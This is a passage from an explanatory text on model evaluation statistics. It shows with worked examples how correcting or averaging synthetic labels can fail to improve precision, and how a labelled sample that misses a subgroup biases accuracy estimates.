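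Correction may improve precision only slightly in practice. Hou and Wang describe tests on two human surveys in which the best correction increased the effective sample size by about 14% in one setting. When λ, the weight given to the predictions, was fixed at 1, the corrected estimates were less precise than estimates from the human answers alone, because weak predictions at full weight added more noise than they removed. A developer should therefore estimate the weight instead of assuming it is 1, and allow for the extra uncertainty.

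Averaging the real and synthetic scores is simpler but riskier. In another example from Hou and Wang, the real score has a standard error of 5 points, while the synthetic score has a standard error of 1 point and a bias of 10 points. Weighting by precision alone gives the synthetic score 96% of the weight. The average then has a typical error of almost 10 points, twice that of the real score alone. The best weight for the synthetic score is about 20%, but this only reduces the typical error to 4.5 points. Finding that weight also requires knowing the bias.

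### When the real sample misses a group

Suppose that all 100 expert-labelled patients are residents of the place where they fell ill, while 10% of the target population are travellers. The non-expert labels overstate the model's accuracy by 10 points for residents and 40 points for travellers. The overall correction should be 13 points (90% of 10 plus 10% of 40), but the labelled sample gives 10. The estimate of 72% should therefore have been 69%, and the estimated accuracy on travellers would be 30 points too high. As with the patients a filter excludes, the margin of error wouldn't reflect this.

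Weighting has the same limits here as in a filtered benchmark, so if the labelled sample has no travellers, the developer has to label some or assume a limit on the error. If the developer assumes that the cheap labels' error for travellers is within 30 points of their error for residents, the overall score could be off by up to 3 points in either direction. That may be acceptable for a general claim about the model, but the score for travellers could still be off by up to 30 points.
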